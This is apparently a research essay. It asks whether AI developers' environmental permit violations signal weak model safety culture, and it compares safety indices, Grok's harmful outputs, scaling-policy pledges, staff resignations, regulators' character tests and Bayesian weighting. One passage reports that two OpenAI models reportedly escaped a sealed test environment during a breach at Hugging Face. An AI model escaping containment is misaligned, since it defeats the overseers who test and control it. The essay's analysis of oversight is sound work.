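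The reply is therefore strongest when outsiders can identify the person or policy that connects the two departments. If evidence showed that a chief executive had overruled an environmental specialist to start the turbines early, for example, outsiders would have reason to ask whether model testers had been treated the same way. There is no known evidence of this kind about xAI. Its environmental consultant publicly defended the 364-day argument, so the company appears to have followed its specialist's advice, though it had chosen and paid the specialist.

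Policies on speaking up may link a developer's infrastructure record to its safety culture better than permits do, because they often cover a whole company. MSHA received no safety complaints about underground conditions at Upper Big Branch for about four years before the explosion, even though it offered an anonymous hotline. Miners later testified that they had feared for their jobs. If an AI developer punished a technician for reporting a turbine fault, or made all staff sign agreements discouraging contact with regulators, its model testers would also have reason to stay silent.

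## Do developers with poor infrastructure records also handle model safety badly?

Researchers could compare violations with injuries across hundreds of coal mines, but only a few companies train leading AI models. Comparing their infrastructure records with their model safety can therefore give only a rough answer. The companies to compare are xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI ran gas turbines without air permits, and the other companies' records range from a breach of permit limits to no known violation. The comparison also needs a measure of model safety that doesn't include infrastructure compliance.

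### How outsiders grade model safety

The broadest recent measure is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from more capable AI), governance, and information sharing.

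Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), each covering the domains in their own field. The experts decided how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. It keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how far they agreed. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). xAI scored 0.65, behind two Chinese companies.

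The institute did not grade Microsoft or Amazon. It chose companies mainly by their models' performance on a public leaderboard, so the omission is not a judgement on their safety. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) announced a second rating from the same month, which ranks the safeguards on leading models. Safeguards are one part of model safety, so the institute's index is better for comparing whole companies.

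None of the index's 37 indicators covers energy, emissions or permits, and the institute lists environmental costs among the harms its measures miss. Comparing its grades with permit records is therefore not circular, though reviewers who knew about xAI's turbines could still have been influenced by them.

The index has other weaknesses as a measure of safety culture. One indicator records whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. For the first time since the index began, xAI did not answer, which could mean that it avoids scrutiny or only that it has little regard for this institute. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to distinguish poor safety from poor disclosure, and that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

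The order can also change quickly. The December 2025 edition put xAI fourth and Meta sixth, and Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, named both among the companies with the worst grades. Meta was then the lowest-ranked American company, although xAI had already run turbines without permits at two sites. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reports that by July Meta had risen to fourth and xAI had fallen to seventh. Part of xAI's fall may be due to the July edition's new indicator on major safety incidents, since xAI had just had a serious one.

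### The Grok incidents

xAI's chatbot, Grok, replies to users in public on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the code that passed instructions to the chatbot, which had been live for about 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not at fault. The day after the Hitler posts, xAI launched Grok 4, the model it released without a safety report.

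xAI had given a similar explanation in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. It promised then to review changes to Grok's instructions and to monitor the chatbot around the clock. Any company can miss a bad instruction, but the July failure is more worrying than the May one by INSAG-4's standard, because xAI had already investigated this kind of fault and its remedy didn't work.

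The incident of January 2026 was larger and lasted longer. Grok undressed people in photographs when users asked it to. The Future of Life Institute cites a count of about 6,700 sexualised or "nudifying" images an hour over one day. It also cites researchers' estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. On 4 January, xAI warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 15 January, it announced technical measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Investigators then found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X. Three teenagers sued xAI in March.

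xAI's first response treated the problem as its users' behaviour, although the company controlled what Grok would produce. Its second response restricted one route and left another open. This resembles its conduct in Southaven in one respect: xAI continued a disputed practice while people outside the company were objecting to the harm. There are differences too. It had a regulator's written consent for the turbines and nothing comparable for the images, and it restricted the images within weeks but kept adding turbines for months.

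Other developers have also had serious incidents. In 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Twelve OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT and recommended telling the police. According to the institute, OpenAI allegedly rejected that advice and only banned the account, eight months before the attack. OpenAI at first defended its decision, saying the account had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. If this report is accurate, managers overruled staff on a safety question, and outsiders rarely get that kind of evidence about a developer's safety culture.

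Court filings alleged that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved giving minors access to romantic chatbots despite warnings from the company's staff. Meta called this a selective reading of its documents. A New Mexico jury then found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, with penalties of $375 million. The verdict concerned the company's platforms in general, so it is less direct evidence about Meta's AI models.

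### Reports and tests when rivals are close

Developers normally publish a safety report, often called a model card or system card, when they release a model. xAI published its report on Grok 4 on 20 August 2025, about six weeks late. But Google had also published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model in March 2025, having described the release as experimental. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Google and OpenAI each used a label to explain the missing report, as one would expect from creative compliance. The labels may also have been fair, since GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model.

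The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers had finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. Those tests came too late to cover some of the risk, because staff can misuse a model, or the model can malfunction, before its public release. The institute's reviewers found "gaping holes" in xAI's own testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could automate AI research.

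On this evidence, xAI has the weakest model safety practice, but late reports and shortened tests distinguish it from its rivals less clearly than its turbine record does.

### Clauses about competitors

Most leading developers have published a safety framework describing how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. A promise to pause is hardest to keep when a competitor carries on. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

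Anthropic's change is the best documented. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023), it committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 (February 2026) dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that an executive justified the change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

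The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends safety measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen.

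In place of the old pledge, Anthropic makes three narrower commitments:

- If it clearly leads the field with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will match or exceed those measures, and delay until it can.
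- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

The first commitment applies when a delay hurts Anthropic least. The second stops applying if even one rival with a comparable model is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision open. If pressure decides how developers behave, one would expect a policy like this, which commits a company to caution while it leads and lets it use its own judgment once it doesn't.

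One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Commenters on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* debated whether an earlier account of such commitments had promised a unilateral pause. That account had described delaying "if needed", and one commenter thought it would be strange to assume this made an exception for when rivals were not delaying.

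In Anthropic's favour, it openly announced and explained the change, and a company that doubts it will keep a promise does better to withdraw it than to break it in secret. But a commitment to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. Anthropic withdrew its pledge before it faced that situation, so nobody will learn whether it would have kept the pledge.

An earlier edit is closer to creative compliance. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk it was guarding against, and that its other main worry did not depend on theft. It recorded the edit in a public list of changes. The timing is suspicious,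 but it doesn't show that Anthropic changed the rule to fit the model, because it is unclear whether Claude Opus 4 would have failed the older version.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose April 2025 text appears to be the latest in force, allows OpenAI to adjust "the level of safeguards that we require" if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

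These conditions are stricter than the one-sentence OpenAI summary quoted in Fortune (2025) suggests, but a careless rival could make them easier to meet. Once a rival has released a model that helps people make weapons, a second such model may add little to the total risk, which makes the first condition easier to satisfy. And if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could have more than the rival and still have very few. If several developers adopted the same clause, the least careful one would lower the minimum for all of them.

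xAI poses a different problem for the comparison. The institute found that its framework names nobody with authority to make decisions and connects no threshold to a decision about release, which leaves the thresholds "effectively non-binding". But xAI doesn't appear among the companies that weakened a pledge to pause. A count of broken or diluted promises would therefore make Anthropic look worse than xAI, mainly because Anthropic had promised more.

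### Costly decisions in 2026

Developers have sometimes accepted losses to keep a safeguard. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. The institute's reviewers still criticised its other military work, including a reported link between its model Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved.

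OpenAI's decision followed an accident in July, when two of its models reportedly escaped a sealed test environment and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were breached. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* added that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. Kanchwala's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs. That is a real sacrifice for a developer short of processors. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating and said that stronger safeguards were required.

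Other evidence from the same weeks is less favourable. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still rewriting the framework when Astra seemed to have reached that level. The Financial Times reported that, in July, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

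### The resignations of Coxon and Robinson

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were developing AI responsibly, according to Huamani (2026). He gave up money by leaving two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

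The most prominent replies came from Anthropic staff. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, also confirmed some of Coxon's claims.

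By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026) includes OpenAI's reply that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. The pause in August supports that reply, at least for one case. Even so, Robinson's complaint is more direct evidence about safety culture than any air permit, because his job was to describe the company's safety work.

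Ranking developers by such resignations would be a mistake, however. Anthropic and OpenAI employ many people who joined because they worried about AI, and they are the most likely to leave in protest. Anthropic also promises in its policy that it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff raising safety concerns, but the institute's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing such an agreement. Hubinger and Marks could agree with a critic in public and keep their jobs, whereas the miners at Upper Big Branch had been afraid to complain. If outsiders hear nothing from a company, it may be safe, or its staff may be scared or indifferent.

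### Ranking the two records

The infrastructure ranking treats a developer's own conduct as worse than a supplier's. Within each group, running equipment without a permit ranks as worst, followed by exceeding a permit's limits, and then by using a lighter form of review that the regulator allowed. The model safety ranking follows the institute's scores. In both columns, 1 is the worst, and the letters mark judgement calls.

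| Developer | Infrastructure rank | Reason | Model safety rank (score) | Does the case fit the hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1 (a) | Ran its own turbines without permits | 1 (0.65) | Yes |
| Microsoft | 2 (b) | Exceeded permit limits at its own site | No grade | Unknown |
| Amazon | 3 (b, c) | Pollution controls failed at its own site | No grade | Unknown |
| Anthropic | 4 (c, d) | Rents from a supplier with a disputed record | 5 (2.66) | No |
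| OpenAI | 5 (d) | Partner in a site built under lighter permits | 4 (2.28) | Neither clearly |
| Google | 6.5 (e) | No violation found | 3 (2.01) | Weakly |
| Meta | 6.5 (e) | No violation found | 2 (1.32) | No |

- (a) xAI comes last although no court has yet found it liable. A judge has rejected its reading of the rules, and no other developer ran so much equipment without permits.
- (b) Microsoft ranks below Amazon because it chose to keep its generators running, while Amazon's equipment failed and Amazon reported the fault.
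- (c) Amazon ranks below Anthropic only because the rule puts a developer's own conduct first. Someone who cares more about the seriousness of the conduct could reverse them.
- (d) Anthropic ranks below OpenAI because its supplier had run turbines without permits, whereas Texas approved the plant at Abilene.
- (e) Google and Meta tie for the best place because nobody has connected them with a violation in the cases compared here. A full search of state files might move either of them.

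Using the index alone to measure model safety is also a judgement call. The evidence on late reports, competitor clauses and resignations would probably still put xAI last, but reasonable people could use it to rank the other developers in several ways.

xAI is the clear case in favour of the hypothesis. Google fits weakly, with no known violation and a middling grade. Meta is a clear exception, because it has no known violation here and the second-lowest grade of the five. Anthropic is an exception in the opposite direction: it accepted a supplier with a disputed permit history and has the highest grade. How strong an exception it is depends on how much of that supplier's conduct one attributes to Anthropic.

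### What seven companies can prove

xAI comes last on both lists in the table, but this is weak evidence of a link. If the lists were unrelated, the same company would still come last on both one time in seven, or one time in five among the five companies with grades. In the December 2025 index, Meta ranked below xAI, so xAI would not have come last on both lists.

A rank correlation compares the whole order of two lists, not just who comes last. It is 1 if the orders match, −1 if one reverses the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the five graded companies, the correlation between grades and infrastructure ranks is 0.05. Using the December grades instead would make it −0.31.

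Microsoft and Amazon have no grades, so the correlation for all seven companies is unknown, but trying every position the two could take gives a range from −0.23 to 0.67. It would be highest if both ranked just above xAI, with Microsoft below Amazon, and lowest if they took the top two places, with Microsoft first. Researchers usually treat a correlation as more than chance only if unrelated rankings would produce one at least as strong, in either direction, less than 5 per cent of the time. With seven companies, the correlation must reach about 0.79, so even the highest possible value is too low. If judgement call (d) went the other way and Google ranked ahead of Meta on infrastructure, the highest value would be 0.71, which is still too low.

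With five companies, only a perfect match or an exact reversal of the ranking would pass the test. Swapping two neighbours in a perfect match would be enough to fail it. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways, and only two of those match or reverse a given ranking, so chance would produce one or the other about 1.7 per cent of the time.

Without xAI, the correlation reverses to −0.95, so among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, the developers with better model safety tend to have worse infrastructure records. This doesn't show that permit trouble makes a developer careful. Four companies can be ranked in only 24 orders, so even a perfect correlation in either direction would arise by chance one time in twelve, and no result from four companies can pass the test. The reversal also depends on treating Google and Meta as clean because nobody has connected them with a violation. The results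 without xAI therefore don't support the hypothesis, but they aren't good evidence against it either.

There are also too few developers to rule out a modest link. Suppose the true correlation were 0.34, the product of three correlations generously estimated at 0.7 each. A study of seven developers would miss it roughly nine times in ten. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 66 developers, and a correlation of 0.125 would require about 500. Both figures exceed the number of companies training leading models.

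Another problem, which better statistics would not fix, is that the hypothesis came from the xAI case. People noticed that the company had both unpermitted turbines and a reckless chatbot, and proposed that the two go together. A hypothesis built from one case will fit that case whether or not it holds for other developers, so counting xAI as confirmation uses the same observation twice.

This problem gets worse as the number of records people could compare grows. Critics of a company can look at its lawsuits, taxes, staff turnover, advertising, factory injuries and much else. Suppose there are ten such records for each of seven developers, and none is related to model safety. There is still a 79 per cent chance that the developer with the worst model safety also comes last on at least one of the ten. If critics write only about the record that matched, readers will see a connection and won't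 hear about the other nine that were or could have been checked.

The events also happened in the wrong order to test prediction. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before Microsoft's settlement in September and the October ruling against xAI's reading of the rules. A fair test would use developers whose records weren't the source of the hypothesis, and would fix the ranking before anyone knew the outcome. Google's and Meta's next ten sites could supply such records. xAI could be included, but only for what it does after someone has written down a prediction.

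## How much weight should a poor record carry?

Seven developers are too few to show how much a permit record reveals about model safety, so anyone who uses such a record has to judge how much weight to give it. Regulators and prosecutors have made similar judgements for decades, because they often have to decide whether misconduct in one field should count in another.

### Broadcasters and felonies

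US law requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio and television stations, to consider an applicant's character. For many years the FCC had no written policy on what to look for, and its decisions were inconsistent. It then adopted two different policies within four years, according to Garland's (2000) appeals court ruling in *Contemporary Media, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*.

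In 1986 the FCC chose to concentrate on applicants' breaches of its own rules. It would normally consider other misconduct only if a court or agency had already ruled on it and it involved fraud against a government agency, criminal dishonesty or anti-competitive conduct in broadcasting. The FCC thought these offences were relevant to whether an applicant would tell it the truth and follow its rules. As an exception, it could consider conduct bad enough to "shock the conscience" before any ruling.

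By 1990 the FCC had decided that this was too narrow. The Roanoke Times article *FCC Modifies Rule on Criminals, Licenses* (1990) described the change as reversing a Reagan-era rule. Any felony conviction became relevant, because the FCC now believed that "a propensity to comply with the law generally" helped to show whether a broadcaster would follow FCC rules. A conviction did not automatically disqualify anyone. The FCC also considered how wilful, frequent, recent and serious the misconduct was, whether managers or owners took part, and what they had done to put it right.

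The agency's 1990 policy resembles the reasoning of people who infer model safety from a developer's turbine compliance. Its 1986 policy was closer to their critics' view, and the law it was applying did not change in between.

The FCC used the later policy to revoke the licences of three companies that owned five radio stations in Missouri and Indiana. A court had convicted their sole owner, Michael Rice, of sexually abusing five children. The companies argued that the crimes had no connection with broadcasting. Garland, writing for the court, replied that the FCC relies on broadcasters to police themselves, so any felony conviction is at least relevant to whether it can trust them. The companies had also told the FCC that Rice no longer had any role in running the stations, although he was still heavily involved. Garland took this as confirmation that someone who breaks serious laws will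 also deceive a regulator. But this is only one case, and the two kinds of misconduct were connected, because the companies lied about the consequences of the crimes.

Other convictions have carried less weight. *ALJ Declines to Rubber Stamp EB Position on License Revocation* describes a 2022 decision about Michael Hubbard, a former speaker of Alabama's House of Representatives who owned a broadcasting company. An FCC judge held that Hubbard's six felony convictions under a state ethics law were serious but did not disqualify him from holding a license.

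### Prosecutors and a company's past

Federal prosecutors consider a company's history when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. In the Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022), Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco told them to give most weight to recent US criminal cases and to misconduct involving the same staff or managers. They should generally give less weight to criminal cases that ended more than ten years before the conduct under investigation, and to civil or regulatory cases that ended more than five years before it. But Monaco added that repeated misconduct may point to a poor compliance culture even if it is older than these limits.

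The current version is in the Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations*, whose section on past misconduct dates from May 2024. It expands Monaco's guidance into ten factors. Prosecutors should ask whether the old and new misconduct had the same root cause, even if different laws covered them, and whether both reflect wider weaknesses in the company's compliance. In a highly regulated industry, they should compare the company's record with those of similar companies. They may also treat a company more severely if it carried on after a warning.

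Under the guidance, prosecutors should give minimal weight to an acquired company's misconduct before the purchase if the buyer has brought the company into a well-designed compliance programme and dealt with the causes of the misconduct. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, could not easily rely on this rule for the Southaven turbines, because their number more than doubled after the acquisition.

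A newer Department of Justice policy applies a narrower test to a different decision, whether to decline prosecution. Under the policy, announced in March 2026, the department would normally decline to prosecute companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as "corporate recidivism". Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes this as a criminal judgment or settlement within the last five years, or one of any age for similar misconduct. DLA Piper's *DOJ announces its first Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) adds that the similar misconduct must be by the same entity. A civil settlement over an air permit, such as Microsoft's in Virginia, would not make a company a recidivist, although prosecutors could still consider it under the broader guidance.

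Under the federal Sentencing Guidelines, as reproduced in Justia's *Determining the Fine*, a judge sentencing a company for a crime committed by a "separately managed line of business" considers only that unit's history. Such a unit has its own management, a high degree of autonomy and its own accounts. Applied to AI developers, this rule would exclude turbine violations by a power subsidiary that really ran itself. xAI's subsidiary in Southaven would probably not qualify, since an xAI vice-president dealt with the regulator and could sign for the subsidiary.

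### Nuclear licences

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a closer parallel to model safety, because it must also judge in advance whether an organisation will control a rare, severe hazard. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC consider an applicant's character.

In 1994 the Georgia Institute of Technology was seeking to renew the licence for its research reactor in Atlanta. A local group objected that the reactor's director had withheld information about a 1987 radioactive contamination incident from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It also alleged that a safety officer who reported the incident had been demoted and had left, claiming harassment. The NRC's staff replied that the university had corrected the main problems by 1988, and that the group needed to show something more recent. In *Georgia Institute of Technology* (1995), the commission let the group make its case.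 It reasoned that a licensing decision involves "predictive findings" about the applicant, and that managers' past performance can help with these if it bears on the decision at hand. The allegations met that condition because the same director was still in charge. The group eventually lost, and the NRC authorised a 20-year renewal in *Georgia Institute of Technology* (1997).

In an earlier case, Houston Lighting and Power had hired Brown & Root to design and build its South Texas nuclear plant. In 1980 NRC investigators confirmed that people at the site had harassed quality inspectors, and they found two apparently false statements in the plant's safety documents. Gutierrez (1982), writing to the judges on behalf of the NRC's staff in *NRC Staff's Proposed Opinion, Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order*, cited the commission's earlier statement that a utility could lose its application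 if it left too much responsibility to its contractor or failed to keep itself informed about the work. Gutierrez also argued that an applicant's willingness to conceal information reveals more about its character than the facts it conceals, because the NRC cannot inspect everything and depends on what applicants tell it.

AI developers that rent data centres have no such duty, but an assessor could still draw on the NRC's approach. In Vineland, for example, the assessor could ask what Microsoft did to find out how its supplier was powering the site, and what Microsoft did once it knew.

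### What the legal tests have in common

The FCC, the NRC and the Justice Department all give a violation more weight if it is recent, if the company committed it knowingly, and if the same managers are still in charge. They also look for a connection between the old conduct and the decision at hand, such as a shared cause, although the FCC relaxed this requirement in 1990. The FCC and the NRC treat deceit as especially serious, and the Justice Department gives companies credit for reporting their own violations.

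Regulators disagree about whether a court or agency must have ruled on a violation before they consider it. The FCC usually requires such a ruling for conduct outside broadcasting. It once renewed a company's radio licences even though prosecutors had charged the company's president with possessing child pornography, because the court had deferred judgment and never entered a conviction. The NRC, by contrast, heard allegations about Georgia Tech that its staff considered closed.

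These tests are legal judgements, and nobody has shown that they predict later conduct. The FCC attributed its 1990 reversal to "further reflection", and Garland describes the reversal without mentioning any study of how broadcasters with convictions had behaved. The Justice Department's limits of five and ten years are round numbers. The institutions also have aims other than prediction, including fairness to the accused and deterrence.

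Waiting for a ruling serves fairness more than prediction. It protects companies from punishment for things they did not do, but a forecaster only needs to know whether the conduct happened and what the company understood at the time. If the drone footage of DataOne's generators was accurate, it was as useful to a forecaster the day before New Jersey fined the company as the day after.

### The arithmetic of updating

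Anyone using a permit record first needs an estimate, made without it, of the probability that a developer's safety culture is weak. Suppose this estimate is 30 per cent. How much the record changes it depends on the record's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a record is if the culture is weak than if it is sound.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 developers, 300 have weak safety cultures and 700 have sound ones. If 39 per cent of the weak group and 30 per cent of the sound group have a certain kind of poor record, the likelihood ratio is 39 divided by 30, or 1.3. Then 117 developers in the weak group and 210 in the sound group have that record. The record therefore raises the estimated probability that a developer has a weak culture from 30 per cent to 117 out of 327, or about 36 per cent.

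If 30 per cent of the weak group and 10 per cent of the sound group had a different kind of record, the ratio would be 3. Then 90 weak developers and 70 sound ones would have that record, and the estimate would rise to 56 per cent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the probability that something is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after seeing the record = odds before × likelihood ratio

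A 30 per cent probability means odds of 3 to 7. Multiplying those odds by a likelihood ratio of 1.3 gives 3.9 to 7, or 36 per cent, and multiplying them by 3 gives 9 to 7, or 56 per cent. The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. Someone who began at 10 per cent would reach only 25 per cent with a ratio of 3.

A clean record changes the estimate less. In the imaginary group, a developer without the first kind of record has a 27 per cent chance of being weak, and one without the second kind has a 25 per cent chance. Most weak developers avoid such a record, as do most of the others, so a clean record does little to tell them apart.

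These ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured one for AI developers. The closest measurements, from accounting studies, suggest a modest ratio. A ratio of 1.3 raises the estimate by about a fifth of its original value, which is similar to the increase in misreporting those studies found among companies with moderately worse records. A ratio of 3 nearly doubles the estimate, and only companies with very bad records showed an increase that large.

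### What would justify 1.3, and what would justify 3?

The weight of a violation depends on how much more often a careless developer would have broken the rule than a careful one. If a careful developer would have broken it nearly as often, the ratio of the two rates is close to 1, and the violation is weak evidence about safety culture however much pollution it caused.

A ratio of about 1.3 suits a violation that many careful companies might commit under the same pressure. For example, the law might be in dispute, or a regulator might have agreed to the conduct. A separate site team might have made the decision, with no sign that anyone responsible for model releases was involved. The record is still slightly informative, because a careless developer would be a little more likely to accept a convenient reading of the law.

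A ratio of 3 requires conduct that would be unusual at a careful developer. For example, a company might keep its turbines running after a court ordered it to stop them, and tell the regulator that they were off. The case would be stronger if internal emails showed that the chief executive made the decision and dismissed a model tester's objection in the same terms. The company would then have acted knowingly and deceitfully, and the same manager and motive would be behind its decisions about both turbines and models.

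Some conduct should lower the estimate. Waiting for a permit despite a power shortage, for example, is presumably more common among careful companies, so its ratio is below 1. A ratio of 0.5 would lower a 30 per cent estimate to about 18 per cent.

### Two sites, one decision

An observer could treat xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven as separate pieces of evidence and multiply their ratios only if a developer's conduct at the second site did not depend on what it had done at the first, apart from the influence of its safety culture. With a ratio of 3 for each site, the combined ratio would be 9 and the estimate would rise from 30 to 79 per cent.

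xAI used the same legal theory at both sites. Once its lawyers and managers had accepted that trailer-mounted turbines needed no permit for a year, they were likely to use the theory again whether or not the company had a sound safety culture. The ratio for the second site should therefore compare only developers that had already done this once. If 95 per cent of those with a weak safety culture would do it again, and 90 per cent of those with a sound one, the ratio is about 1.06. With a ratio of 1.3 for the first site, the second site raises the estimate from 36 to 37 per cent. Counting 1.3 twice would raise it to 42 per cent.

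An assessor could make the same mistake with turbines, days and news reports. The number of turbines may affect a fine, but 69 turbines are not 69 independent pieces of evidence about xAI's safety culture. The legal tests for repetition and knowledge also overlap. A repeated violation is more likely to be a knowing one, so multiplying the ratio for one test by the ratio for the other would count part of the evidence twice.

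Southaven adds evidence that Memphis could not, because xAI had by then received the NAACP's first legal notice, and the EPA's statement followed. Careful developers would have been more likely to reconsider at those points, so the sound group's figure should probably be lower than 90 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, the second site would have a ratio of about 1.6. Most of this new evidence comes from how xAI responded to the warnings rather than from the number of sites.

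### Three records compared

The table shows how the legal tests apply to three cases: xAI's turbines in Southaven, Microsoft's diesel generators in Leesburg, and the gas plant in Abilene that serves OpenAI. The ratios in the last two rows are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Test | Southaven (xAI) | Leesburg (Microsoft) | Abilene (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a court or agency ruled? | Not on liability, though a judge rejected the "mobile" label | Settled without admitting the facts | No violation alleged by the regulator |
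| Recent? | Yes, and continuing | Yes | Yes |
| Knowing? | Knew that others disputed its reading, and expanded | Chose to keep running after a power failure | A lawful choice of permit, made by Crusoe |
| Similar in cause to a model-safety failure? | Possibly: speed ahead of an outside check | Barely | Possibly, if speed decided the choice |
| Same managers? | Same chief executive, but no evidence of shared decisions | No known link to model teams | Another company's managers |
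| Deceit? | None known | None known | None known |
| Illustrative likelihood ratio | 1.5 to 2 | 1 to 1.1 | About 1 |
| Estimate, starting from 30 per cent | 39 to 46 per cent | 30 to 32 per cent | About 30 per cent |

Southaven deserves a ratio above 1.3 because xAI kept adding turbines after the warnings. The ratio should be below 3 mainly because Mississippi's regulator agreed in writing, and a careful company might also have gone ahead with such a letter. A final judgment against xAI based on facts already known would not change the ratio much, but it would change a great deal if xAI defied an order to stop.

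Microsoft's ratio is low because a careful operator might also have kept its customers' servers running. The Justice Department's advice to compare a company with its peers helps here because many data centres in Virginia depend on diesel generators during power cuts. If most of them would have exceeded their permits in a seven-day outage, the breach is almost no evidence about Microsoft in particular. If others had planned for such an outage and stayed within their limits, the ratio should be higher.

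The legal tests barely apply to Abilene, because they assume misconduct and Texas approved the plant. The ratio for OpenAI would rise if documents showed that it had pressed Crusoe to split the project so the public would have less time to object.

### What would happen if someone kept score

A permit record may be somewhat informative now partly because AI developers have had little reason to manage it. They would have more reason to if investors used it to price loans, or if a regulator used it to decide which developer's models to inspect.

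A developer's easiest response would be to have contractors hold the permits. The contractor would own the turbines, apply to the regulator and pay any fine, while the developer bought the electricity. The developer's record would then be clean even though the turbines polluted as much as before.

Suppose that, before developers are scored on their compliance records, 30 per cent of weak developers and 10 per cent of sound ones have a serious violation in their own name, so violations are three times as common among weak developers. Once scoring begins, weak developers move two-thirds of their risky sites to contractors, while sound developers change nothing. If this removes the violation from two-thirds of the weak developers that had one, 10 per cent of each group will have a violation, and the score will no longer distinguish between them. If weak developers moved even more of their sites,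 a violation would become a slightly favourable sign, because it would suggest that the developer had not hidden its permits.

Besides using contractors, a developer could avoid a poor record by building in states with looser permit requirements, settling cases before a court made findings, or looking less hard for its own breaches. Amazon reported its generator fault in Virginia, and a score that counted only violations would penalise it for doing so. The Justice Department tries to avoid this problem by crediting companies that report their own violations, but an investor working from a list of fines would have to read each case to do the same.

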